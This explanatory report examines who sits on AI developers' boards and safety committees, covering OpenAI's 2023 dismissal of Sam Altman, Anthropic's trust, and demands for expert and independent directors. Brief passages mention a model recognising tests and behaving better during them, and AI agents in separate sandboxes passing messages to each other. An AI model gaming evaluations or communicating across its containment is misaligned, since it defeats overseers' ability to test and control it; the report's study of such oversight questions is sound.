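# Board composition demands on AI developers: safety expertise, independence and CEO exclusion

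## Boards, committees and the events that made their membership an issue

A board of directors has legal authority over a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. At the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, its authority extends to whether and when to release a model that might help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon. Who sits on these boards became a public issue in November 2023, when the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed within five days to take him back. Since then, campaigners, researchers and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have made demands about who sits on AI developers' boards and safety committees.

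### What a board does and whom it serves

Most directors work part-time, meet several times a year, and often run other organisations. They learn much of what they know about the company from the managers they supervise. Boards therefore delegate detailed work to committees, small groups of directors that each handle a defined subject. A company listed on a US stock exchange normally has separate committees for the accounts, executive pay and choosing new directors. Some AI developers have added a safety committee.

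A board committee has only the powers that the full board grants it, usually in a resolution or charter that outsiders may never see. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the safety and security of model development and release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, believes that the committee can halt a model's release. But the group has asked OpenAI to publish the written consent in which the directors defined the committee's authority, because nobody outside the company can check the extent of that authority.

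The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the OpenAI business, has made Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on aligning AI systems with human interests, a voting member of its own board and of the SSC. It has also made him a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops and sells the models. A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers but cannot vote, and as a rule owes the company none of a director's legal duties. Through his seat on the Foundation's board, Christiano can therefore vote on who the company's directors are, but he cannot vote on its budget or its choice of chief executive.

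Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) of up to five people who hold no equity in the company and do not sit on its board. A special class of share lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. They also advise management on major decisions, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). As trustees, they have no vote on a model's release. If they object to one, they can try to persuade the directors or replace the ones they elected.

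Directors owe duties of care and loyalty, known as fiduciary duties, and the kind of organisation determines what they must be loyal to. In an ordinary company, they must be loyal to the corporation and its shareholders. Courts in Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, but they give directors less freedom once somebody offers to buy the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis argues that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate.

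A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both PBCs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, lists three interests its directors must balance: shareholders' financial return, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law sets no weights for the three. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the balance, so other members of the public have no claim. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of why it created the trust that the PBC form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it.

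A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general enforces that duty. The OpenAI nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most work) benefits all of humanity. Most of OpenAI's directors sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, so they have duties to both. But OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring agreements with the two attorneys general require the company's directors to consider only the nonprofit's purpose on questions of safety and security.

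### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI was still a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary, and the nonprofit's board governed both. Investors had put in billions of dollars, including about $13 billion from Microsoft, but had received no board seats. Three directors had left earlier that year without being replaced, leaving six. Three of the six worked at the company: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner had come to the board through work on AI policy and safety. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment, Altman welcomed her emphasis on safety as critical to the company's mission.

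On Friday 17 November 2023 Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Their public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in its responsibilities. It gave no other reason and no example. A day later the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and described a breakdown in communication. This was damaging for a board whose legal purpose was the safe development of AI, because the directors had used their strongest power without giving employees, investors or the public a reason they could assess.

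Microsoft had learned of the decision only shortly before the announcement. Over the weekend it offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new research unit and said it would hire other OpenAI staff as well. The board meanwhile went through two interim chief executives, first the chief technology officer Mira Murati and then Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. By Monday most employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, and the count eventually passed 700 of roughly 770. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting for the dismissal, and publicly regretted his part in it.

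The signatories of that letter said the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Employees took this as proof that the directors were unfit, but it is a fair statement of a nonprofit director's duty, which is to the charitable purpose and not to the survival of the business. The employees also had a financial interest in keeping the company together, because a planned sale of staff shares at a valuation of around $86 billion depended on it. The number of signatures alone does not show how many people signed from conviction and how many from self-interest.

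Late on 21 November the two sides announced an agreement in principle. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, at first without board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft obtained an observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

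The dispute over whether the directors had been right to remove Altman continued after the settlement. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the former directors had acted within their discretion, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety. Altman rejoined the board that month. Toner gave a different account in an interview that May, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI never released the full WilmerHale report, so outsiders have to rely on the company's summary and the recollections of former directors. The two accounts are compatible on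 one point, that the directors no longer trusted what Altman told them.

In May 2024 the reconstituted board created a safety and security committee and gave Altman a seat on it. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

### Who holds the seats

The directors who dismissed Altman had chosen one another, and the Foundation's directors still elect their own successors. They alone can appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, and they can also remove them. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the two boards in September 2026, they had the same members except for Kolter, who sat only on the Foundation's. Christiano has since become the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board. The newest members of both boards are David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, whose appointments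 Dina (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

Anthropic's IPO changed how its board seats are filled. Before the IPO, ordinary shareholders elected two directors, holders of preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Now a general shareholder vote fills three of the seven seats, and the seven co-founders control that vote through a single share that carries 50.1% of it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. The trust still fills the other four seats.

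| Body | Members | Who fills the seats |
|---|---|---|
| Both OpenAI boards (Foundation and Group PBC) | Bret Taylor (chair of both), David Vélez, Robin Vince; from the October 2025 roster, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman | Foundation directors elect the Foundation's board; the Foundation appoints the PBC's |
| OpenAI Foundation board only | Zico Kolter (SSC chair), Paul Christiano (SSC member, observer at the PBC) | Foundation directors |
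| Anthropic board, three seats | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president and board chair); Yasmin Razavi, as of 7 October 2026 | General shareholder vote, in which the co-founders hold 50.1% |
| Anthropic board, four seats | Reed Hastings (lead independent director), Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan; one seat vacant as of 7 October 2026 | The trust, with a further approval for one seat |
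| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, five seats | Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Chris Stubbs; one seat vacant at the IPO | Existing trustees, by majority vote |

The six OpenAI directors listed for October 2025 are those who served at the restructuring, except Summers, who resigned the following month. Razavi held the preferred shareholders' seat, a type of seat the new rules no longer include.

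The trust's majority depends on one of its four seats, which requires further approval. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten version of the Associated Press story, the trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, as Reuters reported in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). On this account, the trust can fill three seats on its own, the same number as the founders, and the founders can block its choice for the fourth but cannot choose someone themselves.

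Vacancies matter for the same reason. According to loops, the certificate in force before the IPO let the chief executive break a tied vote, and the trust had left one of its seats empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust itself can be dissolved if all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

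### Companies under their founders' control

At three other leading developers, one or two people ultimately control who sits on the board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together cast a little over half of all votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg casts about three fifths of the votes at Meta. Musk holds a majority of the votes in SpaceX, which acquired his AI company xAI earlier in 2026, according to CNBC's reporting in UA.News' *OpenAI infrastructure chief Katti leaves role and will become adviser*. A director who opposes such a founder can lose the seat at the next shareholder vote, so outsiders can get their demands about these boards met only if the founder agrees or a law requires it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likens Anthropic's new share classes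 to these arrangements, although its founders' majority controls only three of the seven board seats.

### The demands

People who want to change these boards make four main demands. Some directors should have enough technical knowledge of AI safety to judge the evidence about a model's dangers for themselves. Directors, especially safety committee members, should be independent of management, investors and large customers. The chief executive should have no seat on the body that decides whether a model is safe to release. Some seats should go to government appointees or other representatives of the public. Sceptics reply that new members change little unless they also have the information, staff and legal power to stop a release, and can keep their seats after using that power.

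## The case for directors with technical safety expertise

The demand for expertise grew out of the dispute over Altman's dismissal. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's employees told the directors in a November 2023 letter, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". But the employees proposed Bret Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd as lead directors, rather than safety specialists. The board they condemned already had two members who knew a good deal about AI safety: Toner, and Sutskever, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future systems.

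### Who has asked for experts, and in what words

The board that replaced them drew the opposite complaint. Greg Lau, who advises companies on their boards at the recruitment firm RSR Partners, told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI needed directors who knew more about AI and the debate over its direction. Chavez, in *The People OpenAI Should Consider for Its New Board*, wanted a data ethicist, a philosopher of mind, a neuroscientist, a political strategist and a computer scientist with interdisciplinary expertise. Of these, only the computer scientist would clearly be able to read a technical report on a model.

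In May 2024 a petition, *OpenAI: Stop Cutting Corners and Deprioritizing Safety*, went much further. It called for a nonprofit board "predominantly composed of leaders in AI safety and civil society", which would put industry figures in the minority. It seems to have gathered only 84 signatures. A month later, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI* (2024), an open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation "with relevant expertise", but not for experts on the board itself.

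OpenAI soon adopted similar language, describing Kolter's appointment that August as strengthening its governance "with expertise in AI safety and alignment" (OpenAI, 2024). Not For Private Gain later asked that the next director to sit only on the nonprofit's board should know about overseeing the company as well as about philanthropy. Christiano now holds that seat.

Academic proposals focus on committees. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. The research agenda *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs* lists as an open problem how to ensure that board members are competent.

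Published scorecards give companies little credit for expert directors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Four of these concern governance, with one covering legal structure and three covering whistleblowing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risk against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on it, and two scored 90%. A company can score well on this criterion even if no one on that committee understands AI. The criteria do call for "sufficient risk expertise" on the separate committee that advises management.

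### Four kinds of expertise

"Safety expertise" covers at least four bodies of knowledge, and few people have all of them.

A director trained in machine learning can judge whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and whether a model scored well because it had seen the answers in training. Kolter studies the robustness of machine learning systems, and in 2023 his team showed that an automated search could find ways past the safeguards of large language models.

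Alignment research studies whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intended, including in situations they did not test. It covers the possibility that a capable model recognises a test and behaves better during it. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

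Security specialists study adversaries, and at an AI company they protect model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves, because anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model. They also keep test environments sealed and look for weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran US Cyber Command, brought this background to OpenAI's board.

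Risk managers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have developed procedures for handling rare disasters. They decide how much risk to accept before they see the results, record near misses, and give somebody outside the project the power to stop it. Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from these industries. Campaigners who ask for "AI safety leaders" seldom mention these risk managers.

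A safety committee must consider a wide range of subjects. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter listed stolen model weights, AI agents that leak data after reading malicious text, help with bioweapons, and the effects of chatbots on mental health. A machine learning professor has no special training in the last two. One expert seat therefore covers only part of the committee's work, and a demand for "a safety expert" doesn't specify which part.

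### How an expert changes what directors can do

An outside director usually sees a release decision at the end of a long process. Staff run the tests, team leaders choose which results matter, and executives write the summary and recommendation that directors read before a meeting. Each step removes detail, and the people who control the steps often want the release to go ahead.

A director who cannot assess management's safety summary can accept its recommendation or refuse it without being able to explain why. If some engineers think a model is unsafe and their managers disagree, the directors must decide whom to trust. An expert director can ask for a figure missing from the summary, recognise an evasive answer and explain the problem to colleagues. Managers who expect such questions also have a reason to report more carefully, so an expert may make a difference even when she says little.

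This argument depends on some information reaching the board. Even an expert would struggle with inaccurate accounts like those Toner described without other information to compare them with. Staff also sometimes miss the importance of what they see. In May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents in separate sandboxes (sealed test environments) were passing messages to each other, but according to Not For Private Gain, nobody understood the significance at the time. The group could not establish whether OpenAI told the Safety and Security Committee about its earlier sandbox failures.

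Companies also publish little about the risk information their directors receive. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on their descriptions of what goes to senior management and the board, and eight got 25% or less.

### Reading a clean test report

Suppose staff try 300 times to make a new model give dangerous instructions, and it refuses every time. The directors receive a summary listing zero failures in 300 runs. A director without statistical training may conclude that the model never fails.

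If a model has a probability *p* of failing on any run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper limit on *p*, with 95% confidence, is the largest value that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time. For 300 runs, that is just under 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 divided by *n* after *n* runs without a failure.

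If 300 test runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true number could be zero, but a clean report is weak evidence against lower failure rates that would still matter at scale. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass the 300-run test about 74% of the time, then fail around 1,000 times in a million uses. Staff would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000, and three million to bring it down to one in a million.

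The calculation also depends on assumptions that the summary may not mention. Staff might have run ten prompts 30 times each. If the model always responds the same way to a given prompt, they have only ten independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 26%. If the grading software misses half of the dangerous answers, the limit for 300 independent runs doubles to about 2%.

Each kind of expert would take the questions in a different direction.

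| Expertise | Questions about the 300 clean runs |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | How many different prompts did staff use? How often does the grader miss a dangerous answer? Did they test the version they plan to release? |
| Alignment research | Could the model tell that it was in a test? What can it do once staff remove its training to refuse? |
| Security | How long did skilled attackers try, and with what resources? Could one successful method spread to thousands of users? |
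| Risk management | What failure rate did the company agree to accept before the tests? How much harm could a single failure do? Who can delay the release? |

The security questions matter because the average failure rate across ordinary use is a poor guide to the danger from an attacker, who will reuse a method that works and may publish it.

Any director could read these questions off a list, but an expert is better able to judge the answers. For example, "we used a diverse set of prompts" may reassure a director who doesn't think to ask how staff measured diversity. Companies may have no answer to one of the questions, since none of the twelve in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored above zero for stating the risk it would tolerate as a numerical probability and severity.

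### Expertise rules in auditing, banking and aviation

Legislators in other fields have already faced the problem of directors who cannot check what managers tell them. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the act, a listed company must disclose whether its audit committee, which oversees the accounts, has at least one financial expert. A company may lawfully have none, but it must then explain why.

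The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, had to define a financial expert. Its first draft focused on accounting experience. Companies objected that too few people would qualify, and the final version of 2003 also includes people who have supervised finance staff, so many former chief executives qualify. The SEC added that the title brings no extra duties or liability, so that candidates would not refuse it. Anyone defining an AI safety expert would face the same pressure to widen the definition.

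Banking has a stricter rule. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the Federal Reserve's regulations under it require large bank holding companies, now those with at least $50 billion in assets, to have a risk committee on the board. At least one member must have experience in managing the risks of large, complex financial firms. These banks must also employ a chief risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive.

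Silicon Valley Bank was above that threshold when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that management had not adequately informed the full board about the bank's risks. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. A rule about committee membership could not make up for either problem.

Boeing is the best-known example in aviation. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Its board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety until it created one in 2019. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed, partly because the board had lacked such a committee. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. No US law requires other aircraft makers to do the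 same.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The safety committee had existed for more than four years by then. Nobody can tell from one company how many accidents the committee prevented, but the episode shows that having a committee does not prove that production is safe.

### Did expert directors reduce risk?

The best evidence in favour comes from accounting. In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, Agrawal and Chadha (2005) matched each of 159 US companies that had corrected their published earnings in 2000 or 2001 with a similar company that had not. Companies with an independent financial expert on the board or the audit committee were less likely to have needed a correction. The independence of the board as a whole made no detectable difference. The study shows an association, and well-run companies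 may be better at attracting experts.

Investors also seem to distinguish between kinds of expert. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, examined share prices in the three days around 702 appointments to audit committees. Prices rose when the new member had an accounting background but did not react when the person had other financial experience. By this measure, the SEC's broad definition of a financial expert included people whose appointments investors did not value. But the study measures what investors expected, so it cannot show whether the accounts became more accurate.

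Research on banks is less encouraging. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied US banks around the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, as measured by both their balance sheets and their share prices. They performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. The researchers tested whether this was because powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts and found that it was not.

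They concluded that the experts had supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. This is plausible, because a bank's shareholders keep the gains from a risky strategy while depositors, creditors and taxpayers bear part of the losses. The experts may have understood the risks well and judged them worth taking for shareholders.

A study of German banks found a different pattern. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, collected the careers of nearly 600 supervisory board members at the country's 29 largest banks. Board members at state-owned banks had much less experience in finance, and banks with less experienced boards lost more in the crisis. Both studies could be right if a board needs some knowledge to avoid buying what it does not understand, but uses any further knowledge to pursue whatever goal its directors already have. Neither study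 was designed to test this explanation.

An expert director's value to an AI developer therefore depends mainly on what the director is trying to achieve. A company that releases a model early keeps the revenue, while other people bear much of the harm if the model proves dangerous, so its incentives resemble those of a bank before 2008. A director who understands the technology could use that knowledge to delay a release for safety or to find a defensible argument for going ahead. OpenAI's 2025 agreements address this problem directly by requiring safety decisions to be based only on the company's mission, whereas a rule that only requires expertise leaves the problem in place.

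Nobody has produced comparable evidence about AI boards. There are few leading developers, they appointed their expert directors recently, and there is no agreed count of safety failures to compare across companies.

### A small pool with ties to the laboratories

The people who understand these systems best have often worked for the companies that build them. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that roughly 600 people worldwide work full-time on technical AI safety, including staff at the laboratories. A board may have few candidates left after excluding current employees, people with competing interests and people who do not want the job.

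Both of OpenAI's specialists have ties to the industry. Kolter was chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai and, when he was appointed, advised Bosch and Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. Christiano used to work at OpenAI. On the forum LessWrong, one critic commenting on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had historically led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave "in low-integrity ways".

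Directors with outside interests can use their expertise to serve those interests instead of the company's. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Financial Expertise of Directors*, found that companies borrowed more after commercial bankers joined their boards, and that the extra lending went mostly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. Companies with investment bankers on their boards had larger bond issues and made worse acquisitions. In both cases, the advice fitted the interests of the directors' profession.

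The objection applies most strongly to machine learning and alignment researchers. Many security specialists and risk managers from nuclear power or aviation have never worked for an AI company, so a board could draw part of its expertise from them, though they would need time to learn how the models work. Former insiders have the advantage of knowing which results a laboratory tends to leave out of a summary. Even Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has sharply criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien that Kolter had "the sort of background that makes sense for this role".

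### Whether hired staff could do the job

Directors hire auditors to check accounts and lawyers to check contracts, and they don't need to be either themselves. By this reasoning, a board of capable generalists could buy the technical advice it needs.

The safety committee that OpenAI (2024) announced had four directors, Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, none of whom was an AI safety researcher. Its technical knowledge came from executives, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of the safety and security teams, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024). OpenAI also promised outside experts but named only two, the cybersecurity specialist Rob Joyce and the former Justice Department official John Carlin, neither of whom was known for work on AI models. To understand the models, the committee therefore relied on the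 people whose work it was supposed to review.

Advisers who work for the chief executive are also easy to remove. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, discusses legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's argument that internal teams will not survive unless the company's structure includes a power that can counterbalance the chief executive. According to the article, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since its original board was replaced.

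Staff who answer to the board are a better substitute for expert directors. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior, well-paid executive, and if its board's risk committee met often and had an independent member with banking or finance experience. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Because the score combines staff and directors, the result cannot show that staff can replace directors.

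Most AI developers have published little about such staff. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, and the median score for having a senior risk officer who does not own the risks was zero. Seven of the companies also scored zero for internal audit. These scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than it has promised. Calvin's cautious optimism about OpenAI's committee depended partly on whether it could hire staff, and there is still no public sign that it has.

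Staff can put in hours that part-time directors do not have, but they cannot vote. A board's own analysts will sometimes contradict the company's. When they disagree about a model that executives want to release, at least one director has to be able to tell which analysis is better.

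## The case for directors independent of management, investors and customers

Expertise helps a director judge the evidence about a model, but she may still vote in the interests of managers, investors or customers. Managers whose pay, shares and reputations depend on a launch want it to happen on time. Investors gain from early revenue. Large customers want the new model too, and they depend on management for early access and a good price. Campaigners therefore ask for directors without ties to any of these groups. The legal tests of independence are mostly narrower, because regulators wrote them to protect shareholders from managers.

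### How the tests work

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, and gives newly listed companies a year to comply. The board must decide that each independent director has no "material relationship" with the company. Some ties disqualify a director whatever the board thinks, such as having worked for the company in the past three years or having received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it, apart from directors' fees, in any twelve months of that period. Owning even a large block of shares does not by itself disqualify a director, because the exchange's concern is independence from management. Nasdaq's rules are similar but measure payments between companies differently.

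Both exchanges exempt a company from the independent-majority rule if one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. Meta qualifies because of Zuckerberg's votes. OpenAI Group PBC might qualify too if it lists its shares, since only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint its directors. In that case, only the restructuring agreements would require it to have an independent majority.

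Delaware judges consider a director's independence only when somebody sues over a particular decision. They ask whether the director could judge that decision on its merits, given her financial and personal ties to the people who stand to gain from it. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, a judge refused to accept two Stanford professors as independent investigators of insider-trading claims, because the accused directors included another Stanford professor and major donors to the university. In 2016 the state's supreme court found good grounds to doubt that a director of the games company Zynga was independent of its controlling shareholder, Mark Pincus, because she and her husband owned a plane with him.

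A 2025 change to Delaware law made it harder to challenge a director's independence at listed companies. If the board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, judges must now presume that she is disinterested in any deal to which she is not a party. A challenger needs substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption.

OpenAI's test for director independence comes from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the restructuring agreements. It requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". This wording could exclude an investor, a customer or a competitor, so the test as written is broader than either stock exchange's. But the PBC's board decides who meets it, and the agreement sets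 no payment limits and doesn't require the board to publish its reasons.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objected that OpenAI already described some directors as independent despite their business relationships with the company. Boards of listed companies also judge their own members' independence, but within fixed limits set by the exchange. Securities law requires them to name the directors they consider independent and describe the kinds of relationship they took into account.

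Anthropic's rule for its Long-Term Benefit Trust is simpler. Trustees cannot hold any equity in the company, so nobody has to judge how much a shareholding matters. But the rule covers only equity, and it does not apply to the directors the trustees elect.

| Test | Who decides | What rules a person out | Does owning shares matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | The board, within fixed limits | Recent employment; direct pay above $120,000; large payments to or from the director's firm | Not by itself |
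| Nasdaq | The board, within fixed limits | Similar, with a different payment limit | Not by itself |
| Delaware courts | A judge, after a lawsuit | Any tie that would stop the director judging the decision on its merits | Only if it gives the director a different interest from other shareholders |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreement | The PBC's board | Employment or a management role; any tie that could compromise judgement | The board decides |
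| Anthropic's trust | Fixed rule | Holding equity in Anthropic | Yes, always |

### A customer that pays $50 million a year

Suppose a director of an AI developer is also chief executive of a firm that pays the developer $50 million a year. The firm's annual revenue is $20 billion, and the developer's is $30 billion.

Under the NYSE's rules, a director cannot count as independent if payments between the company and the director's firm exceeded $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years. A firm with revenue of $20 billion could therefore pay the company up to $400 million a year before its chief executive stopped counting as independent.

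Nasdaq's limit is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. Here the developer receives the money, so the limit is 5% of its $30 billion in revenue, or $1.5 billion. The limit therefore depends on which company receives the payment and how much revenue that company has.

| Payment | NYSE limit | Nasdaq limit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion firm pays $50 million to a developer with $30 billion in revenue | $400 million: not exceeded | $1.5 billion: not exceeded |
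| The same firm pays $50 million to a developer with $500 million in revenue | $400 million: not exceeded | $25 million: exceeded |
| Developer pays the $20 billion firm $50 million | $400 million: not exceeded | $1 billion: not exceeded |
| Startup with $100 million in revenue pays $5 million to a developer with $30 billion | $2 million: exceeded | $1.5 billion: not exceeded |

The NYSE's payment limit rises with the size of the director's firm, so it is more lenient towards the head of a large bank than towards the founder of a startup. Under Nasdaq's rules, a developer that grows large enough will have almost no customers whose payments exceed the limit. Neither limit measures how much a customer relies on the developer's models, and a bank could depend on them heavily while paying the developer a small fraction of its revenue. A director whose firm falls below the limits is not automatically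 independent, because the board must still decide whether the relationship matters.

### OpenAI directors with business ties

In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards. It described their careers and philanthropy but did not mention that Vélez's company, Nubank, and Vince's, BNY, are OpenAI customers. BNY has a multiyear contract that gives it early access to new models, and it declined to disclose the contract's length or value, according to American Banker's *BNY to give employees advanced version of OpenAI's ChatGPT*. OpenAI (2025) counted 20,000 BNY employees building AI agents. Nubank's assistant handles more than two million customer chats a month, according to a customer profile by OpenAI. Nubank also helps OpenAI find subscribers by offering its customers in Brazil free access to ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription plan,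 for up to a year (Nubank, 2025).

BNY's revenue is close to the $20 billion in the example, so it would have to pay OpenAI roughly $400 million a year to exceed the NYSE's limit. Nubank is smaller, but its limit would also be in the hundreds of millions. Both men would probably pass either exchange's payment test, although outsiders cannot confirm this without knowing what the companies pay.

OpenAI's own test is harder to apply. If OpenAI delays a model, BNY waits longer for it, and OpenAI's managers influence what the bank pays and how early it gets access. Vince therefore has some reason to avoid annoying them. But a bank has a lot to lose from an insecure model, so he might be more cautious than other directors about cyberattacks or leaked data. The business tie is more worrying for dangers that fall mainly on people outside the bank, such as a model helping someone build a biological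 weapon.

Vince will chair the PBC's audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, which relayed a report in the Wall Street Journal. Under the 2025 agreement, only independent directors can sit on that committee, so the PBC's board seems to have decided that he is independent. If OpenAI lists its shares, a federal rule will also stop audit committee members from taking advisory fees from the company, directly or through a firm they run that gives it financial advice. The rule would not cover BNY's payments to OpenAI, but it would cover a fee BNY received for advising OpenAI on a share sale.

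Other directors have AI businesses of their own. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain listed six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Besides Vélez, Vince and Altman, they were:

- Bret Taylor, who runs Sierra, a startup that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo, whose company Quora owns Poe, a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

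All six sit on the PBC's nine-member board. Eight of the nine directors are independent if only a management job disqualifies a director. If these commercial ties also disqualify a director, only three are independent, and OpenAI does not have the majority it promised. Not For Private Gain rates the company as "potentially noncompliant" for this reason and has asked it to publish the standard its board uses to judge independence.

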